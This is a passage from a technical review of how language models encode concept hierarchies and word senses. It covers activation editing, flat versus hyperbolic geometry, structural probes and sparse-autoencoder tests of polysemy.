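The low-rank inverse roughly indicates how much of the activation space the hierarchy occupies. In Llama 3.1 8B, decoding and editing both work best with about 150 to 250 of the 4,096 directions. Sakata and colleagues found these peaks on the test data after choosing their settings, so the range is only a rough description. Relations with more children per parent tended to need more directions for decoding, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across 12 relations, but the correlation for editing was only 0.12.

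The directions that matter for editing differ between domains. When the researchers fitted a map to one domain and tested it on another, decoding often remained fairly accurate, but edits succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. The subspaces the maps respond to also overlap less between domains than within a domain. *Place* and *person* hierarchies thus seem to use partly separate regions of the activation space.

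A comparison of broader and narrower maps makes this picture less uniform. It shows the share of successful edits when several domains or levels have to share a map:

| Maps fitted | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 53% | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| One per level | 53% | 38% | 49% | 31% |
| One per domain | 55% | 51% | 50% | 35% |
| One per domain and level | 57% | 56% | 47% | 35% |

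In Llama 3.1 8B, using a separate map for each domain raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, while using a separate map for each level adds little. In the other models, separate domain maps add only 2 to 4 points. A single matrix can respond to several subspaces if its training examples cover all of them, so these small gains are consistent with the poor transfer from one domain to another. A model with domain-specific subspaces therefore need not have a different child-to-parent computation for each domain.

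*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports similar evidence from a sparse autoencoder that combines latents into groups. One group in Mistral-7B responds to cities, countries and continents, as a subspace for places would.

Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the domains have a similar internal shape. They used persistent homology because no city corresponds to a particular animal, so the vectors could not be compared directly. This method expands a ball around each point and records the sizes at which the balls join into clusters and at which loops appear or disappear. The average distance between the records of two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline. The baselines were random vectors and the activations of nouns from four collections of ordinary text.

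This similarity is weak evidence for a shared hierarchy. The vectors for the domains have passed through the inverse map and have length 1, while the noun activations come straight from a layer, so the processing may account for some of the difference. A better baseline would be vectors for unrelated categories passed through the same inverse map. Persistent homology also does not record which points join, so two clouds could produce the same result even if countries grouped by continent in one and animals grouped at random in the other. In plots of the vectors, concepts from the same branch tend to lie together and different levels often separate within a branch, but this is only a visual check.

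### Moving Tokyo to France

If a model treats Tokyo as a French city, it should also place Tokyo in Western Europe and in Europe. If it treats Tokyo as a Chinese city, the region and the continent should stay the same. Sakata and colleagues tested this by changing only the vector for the country and then asking separately about the country, the region and the continent. The question was always worded the same way, so eight examples before it showed the model which level to give, for instance by pairing other places with their continents.

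The table shows the results for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B. A change counts as successful if the new label becomes more probable than the old one. A label counts as preserved only if it remains the most probable of all the options.

| New country for Tokyo | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (same region) | 42% changed | 85% preserved | 85% preserved |
| Singapore (same continent, new region) | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% preserved |
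| France (new continent) | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

The cities and countries named here are examples, and the results cover all edits of the same type. In edits like the move to France, the support vector machine's vectors changed only 14% of the country labels, 33% of the region labels and 37% of the continent labels. Averages of the children preserved labels slightly better than Linear Hierarchical Encoding but changed fewer of them. An edit that has no effect also preserves labels, so preservation and change rates are meaningful only together. Without any edit, most of the change rates were close to zero.

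The results follow the hierarchy to some degree, but they do not show that the model derives the continent from the country. If it did, we would expect the country to change at least as often as the continent, but the continent changed about twice as often. The difference was larger for people, though the sample included only 28. When an edit moved a person to an occupation in a different broad group, the broad group changed in 71% of cases and the occupation in only 4%.

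The decomposition by Park et al. suggests a simpler explanation, which requires no chain of inference inside the model. If the vector for *France* contains a component for *Europe*, and the vector for *Japan* contains one for *Asia*, then *France* minus *Japan* already includes *Europe* minus *Asia*, and the edit would change the continent directly. In *China* minus *Japan*, the components for *Asia* and *Eastern Asia* would cancel, so the region and the continent would stay the same. This would explain both the changed and the preserved labels, but Park et al. derived the decomposition for the output layer, and nobody has established it for these vectors.

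The rates also don't show how many places ended up with a consistent new path, because the researchers report each question separately. In the edits to a new continent, at most 30% of the places can have changed at all three levels. Across all five domains, 35% of the required changes succeeded in Llama 3.1 8B. In 86% of the failures, the model's top answer was the same before and after the edit, so edits usually failed because they were too weak, rather than because they sent the model to the wrong part of the tree. Edits succeeded slightly more often for better-known names, as measured by Wikipedia page views (correlation 0.22).

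Researchers can also make a permanent change by editing the model's weights. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) reports that these edits spread more strongly down a hierarchy than up it, and that facts at the bottom were the easiest to change reliably. Reliably changing which country the model places a city in would therefore not guarantee that the city's other memberships change too.

### Membership or resemblance?

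In the exact theory of Park et al., every member of a category has the same readout. The middle layers do not separate categories this cleanly. According to a measure based on human judgements, bees are more similar to birds than penguins are. Rodriguez and colleagues used such cases to test whether the directions they had found represent category membership or similarity.

On a balanced set of questions, copying these directions had the predicted effect in 85% of cases in Gemma-2-9B. The rate fell to 67%, where chance is 50%, when the researchers used only members that are unlike their category and non-members that resemble it. When they measured similarity from the use of words in text, the rate fell less, from 90% to 85%. The directions therefore carry some information about membership, but they also carry information about resemblance. Sakata and colleagues' tests do not separate the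 two, and we would expect resemblance to produce errors such as placing the dolphin among the fish.

Other concepts in the middle layers are mixed in a similar way. Kozlowski and Boutyline built 32 contrasts from pairs of opposites and found that many were far from orthogonal. In Llama 3.2 3B, three directions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the contrasts, compared with about 9% if all 32 were orthogonal. The cosines between contrasts matched the associations that people reported in a survey. They also predicted the side effects of steering. For example, pushing "piano" towards *beautiful* made the model more likely to call it soft.

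This finding shows that changing one concept in a middle layer can predictably change others. It does not refute the finding of right angles at the output layer, because these contrasts are not related as parent and child and the researchers did not whiten the activations.

Context also changes how a model represents a word. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and then in prompts that drew attention to, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes, and measured how each word's activation moved. Across the models and layers they examined, the leading direction accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance in this movement, far less than it would if asking about categories moved all words in the same way.

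However, concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones, and the pattern of movements in one model helped to predict those in another. Hu and colleagues conclude that steering with a single vector is a useful approximation that leaves out meaningful differences between words. A vector for *animal* may therefore work better for some animals and prompts than for others.

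## Is the tree stored in flat or curved space?

The parent vectors that Sakata and colleagues found in the middle layers, like the ones Park et al. found at the output, belong to ordinary flat space, where Pythagoras' theorem holds. Since 2017 many researchers have argued that trees fit better in hyperbolic space, which is curved. A tree does need fewer dimensions there, but the evidence that trained networks arrange their activations in a curved way is much weaker.

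### Why a growing tree runs out of room

In a binary tree, each level has twice as many nodes as the one above. If we draw the tree on a flat sheet, with the root in the centre and level $\ell$ on a circle of radius $\ell$, the circumference is $2\pi\ell$, so each level gains only about 6.3 units of room while its number of nodes doubles. In a hyperbolic plane of curvature $-1$, a circle of radius $r$ has circumference $2\pi\sinh r$, where $\sinh r = (e^r - e^{-r})/2$, so each level has about 2.7 times as much room as the one before.

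| Level | Nodes | Flat circumference per node | Hyperbolic circumference per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.98 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.061 | 68 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00012 | 1,454 |

In hyperbolic space with curvature −1, the available room grows about 2.7 times with each unit of distance from the center. A tree with ten children per node grows faster than that per level, but lengthening each step between levels from 1 to 2.4 units makes enough room for it.

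Extra flat dimensions help too. The volume of a ball in $d$ flat dimensions grows as $r^d$, so for any fixed $d$ the tree's exponential growth eventually exceeds it. But in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, $2^\ell$ does not overtake $\ell^{2048}$ until the tree has about 30,000 levels.

Flat space also gets some distances wrong, however many dimensions it has. Take *animal* with the children *dog*, *cat* and *trout*, each one step from *animal* and two steps from each other. To preserve these distances, *animal* must lie exactly halfway between *dog* and *cat* and also halfway between *dog* and *trout*, which would put *cat* and *trout* at the same point. *Trees and Markov convexity* (2007) cites a theorem by Bourgain that in a complete binary tree of depth $k$, the smallest achievable ratio between the most stretched and the most compressed distance grows as $\sqrt{\log k}$. Going from 10 levels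 to 100 makes this ratio only about 1.4 times larger.

### The Poincaré distance

The idea of storing word hierarchies in hyperbolic space became popular through Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*. They gave each word a point inside a ball of radius 1 and measured the distance between two points as

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|u-v\|^2}{m(u)\,m(v)}\right), \qquad m(x) = 1 - \|x\|^2.$$

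The numerator is twice the squared flat distance. The factors in the denominator, $m(u)$ and $m(v)$, shrink towards zero near the edge of the ball, so the same flat distance corresponds to a longer distance in the curved space there, and the edge is infinitely far from the centre. The function arcosh, which behaves like a logarithm for large inputs, converts the result into a distance. General concepts can be placed near the centre, fairly close to everything, while the many specific ones spread out near the edge.

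To see why this suits a tree, place two points at right angles to each other, both at a flat distance $t$ from the centre:

| $t$ | Direct distance | Distance via the centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 2.20 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 5.20 | 5.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 9.89 | 10.59 | 0.93 |
| 0.999 | 14.51 | 15.20 | 0.95 |

In a tree the ratio is 1, because the path between siblings goes through their parent. In flat space it would stay at 0.71 for every $t$. Here the path through the parent is never more than about 0.69 longer than the direct path, so longer steps make the relative error as small as we like.

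De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, used this property to calculate positions for WordNet in only two dimensions. Many of the points lie so close to the edge that each coordinate needs almost 500 bits, whereas 32 bits are enough with ten dimensions. The extra precision offsets part of what hyperbolic space saves by using fewer dimensions.

### WordNet in a few dimensions

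Nickel and Kiela trained hyperbolic and flat vectors for WordNet's 82,115 nouns so that each noun would be closer to its hypernyms than to unrelated nouns. Their main score, mean average precision, is 100% if every noun is closer to all its hypernyms than to any unrelated noun. With five dimensions, the hyperbolic vectors scored 82% and the flat ones 2%. Even with 200 dimensions, the flat vectors scored 17%.

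The flat baseline turned out to be faulty. When Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, retrained both kinds of vector with the original code, the gap closed at 50 dimensions:

| Dimensions | Flat, 2017 | Flat, retrained | Hyperbolic, 2017 | Hyperbolic, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 82.3% | 85.6% |
| 20 | 8.7% | 11.2% | 85.5% | 89.1% |
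| 50 | 14.0% | 88.9% | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 91.7% | 85.7% | 89.2% |
| 200 | 16.8% | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.3% |

Bansal and Benton suspect that the 2017 experiment confined the flat vectors to a ball of radius 1, a limit that only hyperbolic vectors need. When they imposed this limit themselves, the flat vectors' score at 50 dimensions dropped to 10.6%. Hyperbolic space therefore does have an advantage, but only in spaces with far fewer dimensions than a language model's.

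A tree can be stored compactly without curvature. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) stores WordNet's nouns in a three-dimensional version of the spacetime of special relativity, which is flat but treats time differently from space. Each noun is an event, and a child must come late enough for a light signal from its parent to reach it. Among all the events that could have sent a noun a signal, its parent is the one with the smallest value of $\Delta t^2 - \Delta x^2$, where $\Delta t$ and $\Delta x$ are the separations in time and space. The algorithm that positions the nouns mostly moves them in time, then repairs the roughly 10% whose retrieved parent is wrong.

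This recovered the hierarchy of all 82,115 nouns without a mistake. The researchers had first reduced WordNet to one line of ancestors per noun, so the result is not directly comparable with the table. On a smaller tree of 1,182 mammals, they kept the nouns with two parents and again made no mistakes, while Nickel and Kiela's five-dimensional vectors scored 92.7%. In all these experiments, however, the algorithm receives the tree and only has to store it, whereas a language model receives text.

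### Reading a tree from flat distances

The first well-known trees in a language model's activations were grammatical. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", *was* is one link from *chef* in the sentence's parse tree and four links from *store*, even though *store* is right before it. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) trained a matrix $B$ so that the squared distance $\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$ between two words' activations would match the number of links between them. They trained a second matrix so that the squared length $\|Bh_i\|^2$ would match a word's depth in the tree. They found such matrices for ELMo and for BERT, an early transformer from Google, but not for simpler baselines.

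According to the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the squared distance worked considerably better than the plain one. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) offered a mathematical reason in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Suppose every link of the tree is one unit long and perpendicular to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the ends of a path of $m$ links are then at a squared distance of exactly $m$. Any tree with $n$ nodes fits into $n-1$ flat dimensions this way. The four-word tree that had no exact flat version has one when distances are squared, with *animal* at the origin, *dog* at (1, 0, 0), *cat* at (0, 1, 0) and *trout* at (0, 0, 1). Every two siblings then have a squared distance of 2.

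This arrangement also suits a network that works with inner products. If the root is at the origin, the inner product of two nodes' vectors is the number of links shared by their paths from the root. Node $x$ falls under node $y$ exactly when $x^{\top}y = \|y\|^2$, which is the same condition as a membership readout of 1 in the theory of Park et al.

In 2,048 dimensions an exact tree can have up to 2,049 nodes. WordNet has about 40 times as many nouns, but the directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular, and Coenen and colleagues point out that random ones come close. The error is easy to estimate. A path of $m$ links contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of steps, and each pair adds an error of about $2/\sqrt{d}$ with a random sign, so the squared distance is typically off by

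$$\sqrt{\frac{2m(m-1)}{d}}.$$

For a path of 20 links in 2,048 dimensions, the error is 0.6, or 3%. A real model stores much more than one tree in the same space, so its errors should be larger, but lack of room is no reason to expect curved space.

### What a better fit with a curved probe means

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, repeated the structural probe with a hyperbolic distance. Their Poincaré probe applies a linear map to the activation, bends the result into the unit ball and measures distances there. The table shows how many of the parse tree's links each probe recovered:

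| Vectors | Flat probe | Poincaré probe |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| Vectors with only word-order information | 48.9% | 45.7% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 83.7% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 85.9% |

The Poincaré probe did no better than the flat one on the two controls, so it isn't simply a stronger parser. Its advantage was larger for long sentences and disappeared as the researchers reduced the curvature to zero. Chen and colleagues suggested that the geometry of BERT's syntax may not be flat.

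But the curvature is part of the probe. If $a$ and $b$ are the flat vectors that the linear map produces for two words, and $\theta$ is the angle between them, the Poincaré distance $d$ satisfies

$$\cosh d = \cosh 2\|a\|\,\cosh 2\|b\| - \sinh 2\|a\|\,\sinh 2\|b\|\cos\theta.$$

The probe therefore uses the same lengths and angles as a flat probe but combines them with a different formula. A better fit means that this formula predicts the links more accurately, but doesn't show that a later layer of BERT computes anything like the formula. BERT's layers consist mostly of matrix multiplications and inner products.

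The case for curvature is also weaker because Chen and colleagues kept fitting the squared distance to the number of links between words. Two words that are each four links below the root, on different branches from it, are eight links apart. The probe's target therefore puts each word at a distance of $\sqrt{4} = 2$ from the root and the two words $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ apart. That is the distance in flat space if the two words lie at right angles from the root, whereas a path through the root would have a length of 4. Flat space can meet such targets exactly, and a sentence of 30 words needs only 29 of the probe's 64 dimensions. The gain of about four points must come from deviations of BERT's activations from an exact tree, or from differences in how well the two probes train.

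Even networks built in hyperbolic space may make little use of its curvature. In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) examined seven published models that represent images and captions in hyperbolic space, with general concepts meant to lie near the centre. All seven kept their vectors so close to the centre that distances differed from flat ones by at most 2.2%. This is partly because the training objective penalises a specific concept that lies outside a cone belonging to the general one, and reducing the curvature widens the cones until almost everything is inside. Kim and colleagues found some weak signs of hierarchy, but no usable ordering from general to specific by distance from the centre.

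Ordinary language models have no curved space built in, but their vectors can still be arranged like a tree. *HELM* (2025), a proposal for hyperbolic language models, reports negative curvature among token vectors, while describing current models as flat because they rely on dot products and norms. Both can be true, just as a tree can be drawn on flat paper. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the distances within groups of four activations behave like those in a tree, and report that final layers are more tree-like than middle ones. Their measure, as they define it, cannot exceed 0.5, but many of their values for middle layers are close to 1, so the numbers are not reliable. Even a reliable low value would not prove branching, because points on a straight line score 0, the most tree-like score.

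### Depth and distance during reasoning

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies trees that are part of a problem the model has to solve. The prompt shows a binary tree of three or seven nodes with shuffled number labels, and the model has to give the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes with a stop on the way. The researchers recorded the activations at the node labels in the model's final answer and reduced them to their ten strongest directions. They then trained a linear map to at most five dimensions, so that distances in that flat space would match distances between nodes in the tree, and a single direction to predict each node's depth.

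The best model, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved 88.5% of the problems. On responses held out from training, the distance probe was typically off by about 0.6 links in the best layer. It was more accurate when the model's answer was right, and it still worked on trees with three or four levels below the root. The depth probe was weaker, with a correlation of 0.37 in its best layer and about 0.2 to 0.3 on the deeper trees.

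Dawes and colleagues then erased the five distance directions and the depth direction from layer 31. Accuracy on problems the model had previously solved fell about as much as when they erased the six strongest directions across all its reasoning text. So the erased directions matter for the task, but perhaps for reasons other than hierarchy. The researchers limited the probes to the ten directions in which the node labels' activations vary most, and these probably also encode the nodes' identities. Erasing six random directions from those ten would have been a more informative control than erasing six from the whole space.

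The results were less clear for GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. GSM8K doesn't supply a tree, so another language model judged which earlier steps each step of the written reasoning depended on. A step can depend on several others, so the result is usually a network rather than a strict tree. In the reasoning model, the best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth, which correspond to 8% and 24% of the variance. The model had solved 364 of the 400 problems. Erasing the distance directions made it fail 20 of those 364 (5.5%), compared with 10 (2.7%) for random directions and 11 for the depth direction.

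A chat model of the same size lost much more, 34 points compared with 6 for random directions. Dawes and colleagues attribute this to more fragile computation rather than a stronger hierarchy. They chose flat, linear probes as the conservative option. Their experiments show that flat distances can recover some of the structure of a reasoning task, but they did not test whether curved distances would recover more.

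## How does a network keep the senses of one word apart?

A word with several senses has several places in a tree of concepts. In WordNet, one sense of "bank" falls under *financial institution* and another under *slope*. A language model starts with the same vector for the token "bank" in every sentence. In simpler models that don't use the surrounding sentence, such a vector is close to a weighted average of the vectors for each sense. In a transformer, attention can then move the starting vector towards the sense that fits the sentence.

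### One vector for several senses

The evidence for the average comes from word2vec and similar methods. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) assume that each short stretch of text has a topic, represented by a vector $c$, and that a word $w$ appears there with probability proportional to $\exp(c^{\top}v_w)$. They prove that, in this model, a word's vector is approximately the average of its neighbours' vectors over all the places where the word occurs, multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every word.

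Suppose "bank" means the financial institution in 80% of its occurrences and the side of a river in 20%. The average over all occurrences is 0.8 times the average over the financial ones plus 0.2 times the average over the river ones. Multiplying by a matrix preserves these weights, so

$$v_{\text{bank}} \approx 0.8\,v_{\text{money}} + 0.2\,v_{\text{river}},$$

where $v_{\text{money}}$ and $v_{\text{river}}$ are the vectors that the two senses would have if they were spelled differently. If these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), "bank" lies at (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine is 0.97 with the financial sense but only 0.24 with the river sense.

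Arora and colleagues tested the formula by making up ambiguous words. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one new word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for each new word. With ten pairs, the cosine between the trained vector and the predicted sum was about 0.9. It was above 0.7 when they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary.

Real words are harder to test because nobody has labelled every occurrence with its sense. The researchers instead estimated a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet. The cosine between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was 0.72 to 0.76. For a word with three senses, we would expect a random vector in the same 300 dimensions to have a cosine of about 0.1.

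### Recovering the senses, and losing the rare ones

The vector (0.8, 0.2) can be split into parts in more than one way. It equals 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1), and also 0.5 × (1, 0.4) + 0.3 × (1, 0). The vectors of other words help to choose between these splits, because "loan" and "deposit" also have a large component along the financial direction, and "shore" and "mud" along the river direction.

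Arora and colleagues looked for a word's senses with sparse coding, which finds a limited set of directions, called atoms, such that each word's vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. They used about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word, which forced many words to share each atom. "Tie" had five atoms. The nearest words to four of them included "trousers" and "blouse", "league" and "championship", "goalless" and "equaliser", and "wires" and "cables". Two of these four are about sport, and the fifth atom, about opera singers, is a mistake, so the atoms match dictionary senses only roughly. Sparse autoencoders later applied the idea of sparse coding to a network's activations.

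A rare sense can disappear because its weight is small. The trained vectors for the made-up words differed from the predicted sums by a squared error of about 30% of the squared length. If we treat this error as random in 300 dimensions, its component along any one atom is typically about 0.03, in units where a sense vector has length 1. With 2,000 atoms to choose from, the largest component that arises by chance is about 0.1. The river sense of "bank", with a weight of 0.2, would stand out, but a sense that accounts for 5% of a word's uses would not. Allowing more atoms per word doesn't help, since Arora and colleagues found that this often added atoms unrelated to any sense.

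### How attention chooses a sense

A transformer can use the sentence to correct the average. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head decides how much to take from every token it can see. Suppose that in "the river bank" one head gives 75% of its attention to "river" and copies the vector (−0.8, 0.8) from there. The activation for "bank" moves from (0.8, 0.2) to

$$(0.8,\, 0.2) + 0.75 \times (-0.8,\, 0.8) = (0.2,\, 0.8),$$

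which is now close to the river sense. These numbers are invented, but researchers have found heads that attend to the relevant word.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" in the Pythia models. They measured how well the distance between a model's two activations for "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings in the 14-million-parameter model and 52% in the 410-million-parameter one. Both models improved sharply after 1,000 to 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, around when certain attention heads began to attend from "lamb" to the word before it.

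In the smallest model, one of the two main heads mostly attended to whatever came just before the noun, so in "friendly sort of lamb" it attended to "of". The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that still attended to the informative word when the researchers moved it or changed its part of speech.

Rivière and Trott then disabled the heads by zeroing the matrices that direct their attention. In the small model, this reduced the share of variation the model explained by 3 percentage points more than disabling other heads in the same layer did, a large loss given that the model explained only 15%. In the larger model, the extra loss averaged about 0.1 points, and there was none in the model's best layer. The larger model has 384 heads, so other heads may perform the same function.

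### Clusters in BERT

The first clear pictures of separate senses came from BERT in 2019. Coenen and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing "die" and plotted the word's activations in two dimensions. Three meanings formed separate clusters, and inside one cluster the points were ordered roughly by how many people had died. A plot of this kind cannot show whether each sense fills a convex region.

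The researchers also averaged BERT's activations for each word sense in a labelled collection of texts, then assigned each new occurrence of a word to the sense with the nearest average. This simple method scored 71.1 out of 100 on a standard test, the best result at the time, compared with 64.8 for always choosing a word's most common sense. The score rose steadily when the activations came from later layers of BERT.

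Context could also push a word towards the wrong sense. When Coenen and colleagues joined two sentences that used the same word in different senses, the share of occurrences whose activation was closer to the average for the wrong sense rose from 2.4% to 8.2%. Adding a random sentence had no such effect, so the shift came from the word's other sense and not just from the longer text.

### Where senses separate in current models

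BERT uses the words on both sides of "bank" to represent it, whereas most current language models are decoders, which use only the words before it. A decoder also has to use the activation at "bank" to predict the next word, which may be why the senses are often farthest apart well before the last layer.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the activations for one word in two contexts, layer by layer. They also copied the activation from one context into the other and let the model continue. The table gives the results for words with unrelated meanings. Distance is one minus the cosine similarity, and the last three columns show how many of the ten most likely next words after copying matched those for the context that supplied the activation.

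| Model | Distance, early | Distance, middle | Distance, late | Match after swap, early | Match after swap, middle | Match after swap, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The swaps in the middle layers are the best evidence that the models use these differences. The late-layer results partly follow from the method, because little computation remains between the copied activation and the prediction. The early-layer results are close to what we would see if the swaps had no effect, because the researchers chose pairs of contexts that shared fewer than 40% of their top predictions before any swap.

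In the late layers, the distances shrink while the predictions differ most. This is possible because two activations with a high cosine similarity can still differ slightly in a direction that strongly affects the prediction. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they give a word with the unembedding vector (0, 3) scores of 3 and −3. This changes the word's odds against a word at (0, 0) by a factor of about 400.

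The distances are less reliable evidence about senses. One of the test sentences begins "The bank of the river", and a decoder computes the activation for "bank" from "The bank" alone, without "of the river". Scott and colleagues checked that distances for ambiguous words exceed those for ordinary words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". But these two sentences contain the same words, so a fairer comparison would use one sense of a word in two unrelated sentences.

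In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how well each layer separates a word's senses. For each word, they took the average angle between its representations in different senses and subtracted the average angle between its representations in the same sense, after correcting both for how similar random words are. In English, the separation peaked about a fifth to a quarter of the way through the Llama 3 models, about a third of the way through Qwen2.5, and in the last third of the GPT-2 models.

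The largest separation, 25 degrees, was in DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT with 434 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 17 degrees. DeBERTa probably benefits from using the words on both sides of the target word, although the models also differ in their training. Almost all the models separated senses better when the senses were different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the verb, so part of the separation is grammatical.

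Probes can give different results from distances. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes for the 1,000 most common senses in a labelled collection performed worst in the middle layers of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and recovered only partly in later layers. Likewise, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that the lower layers of Llama 2 encode word meaning better than the higher ones. But a probe that chooses among the senses of many words can do well by identifying the word and picking its usual sense, which is easiest in early layers. Distances between two uses of the same word don't have this problem, so the probe and distance results may not conflict.

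### Do sparse autoencoders find the senses?

If a layer separates the senses of "space", a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer should ideally have a different latent for each. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to test this in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half the meanings differ, as when one sentence is instead about astronauts walking in outer space. Every target word is a single token in GPT-2 small, the model they tested.

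For each sentence, the researchers find the autoencoder latent that responds most strongly to the target word. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs in which the strongest latent is the same in both sentences, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs in which it differs. Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest latent in which the word has the same meaning, and the F1 score combines precision with recall.

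A few simple cases show why no single score is enough:

| Strongest latent | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per sense | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One per word, whatever the sense | 100% | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| Random | about 0% | about 100% | about 50% | about 0% |

Minegishi and colleagues tested an autoencoder that responds at random, and they warn against relying on specificity alone. The second row shows a similar weakness in F1, since an autoencoder that ignores meaning still scores 67%.

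GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, and the researchers tried dictionaries with 8 to 128 times as many latents. Accuracy rose with dictionary size but levelled off at about 64 times, or about 49,000 latents.

They also compared standard ReLU with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents, and JumpReLU, which sets every value below a threshold to zero. Other researchers had introduced both variants to reconstruct activations more accurately with equally few active latents. ReLU had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, so a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity does not guarantee better separation of senses. The ranking is less certain, because latents that do not distinguish senses can also score well on F1, and the researchers tried only values of $k$ from 96 to 384.

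Specificity improved from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onward, even though reconstruction got worse. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers distinguish meanings better. Within the fourth layer, the attention output had the highest specificity, which fits attention's role in bringing in context. But it also had the lowest F1, and erratic latents would produce the same combination of scores. The distances Scott and colleagues measured in GPT-2 are better evidence for the role of depth because they don't depend on an autoencoder.

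When two uses of a word have different strongest latents, those latents do not always represent different meanings. Minegishi and colleagues checked some latents by computing which tokens they make more likely. For "space", one latent made "flight" and "gravity" more likely and the other "occupied" and "vacated", matching two senses of the word. For "ball" in the sense of a formal dance, the top token was "oons", which completes "balloons". That latent seems to reflect spelling, but the pair would still count as a success because its strongest latents differ.

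### Related and unrelated senses

The two meanings of "bank" are unrelated, but "chicken" the animal and "chicken" the meat are closely related. Linguists call words like "bank" homonyms and often reserve "polysemy" for words like "chicken". WordNet does not record how closely a word's senses are related.

In *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) asked students to arrange the senses of 32 words on a screen, with related senses close together. They compared these arrangements with the distances between the senses' average activations in BERT. The rank correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.06 for random arrangements. Unrelated senses were also farther apart in BERT than related ones, though the researchers had themselves judged which pairs were related.

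The difference between related and unrelated senses is hard to see in individual sentences. *RAW-C* (2021), which introduced the sentence pairs that Rivière and Trott later used, reports that ELMo and BERT separated uses of a word with the same sense from uses with different senses, but barely separated related senses from unrelated ones. Nair and colleagues averaged over many sentences, which removes much of the variation due to context and may explain their clearer result. Scott and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of word in the decoders they tested. In GPT-2's middle layers, the average distance was 0.22 for unrelated meanings and 0.19 for related ones, such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the device.

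Cluster distances therefore reflect relatedness on average, but they aren't a sharp test of it. Some related senses may not form separate clusters. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021) contrasts "rock", which divides easily into stone and music, with "book", which can mean the object or its content. The distance between clusters also doesn't determine whether two senses need separate detectors, since that depends on which other words lie between them.

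Related senses often follow a pattern that many words share. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) found that, in BERT, the similarities between uses of "seagull" as an animal and as meat resembled those for "chicken" and "lamb", although people rarely eat seagulls. BERT may thus have learned something general about animals and their meat, not just two meanings for each word.

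### Ambiguous words in studies of hierarchy

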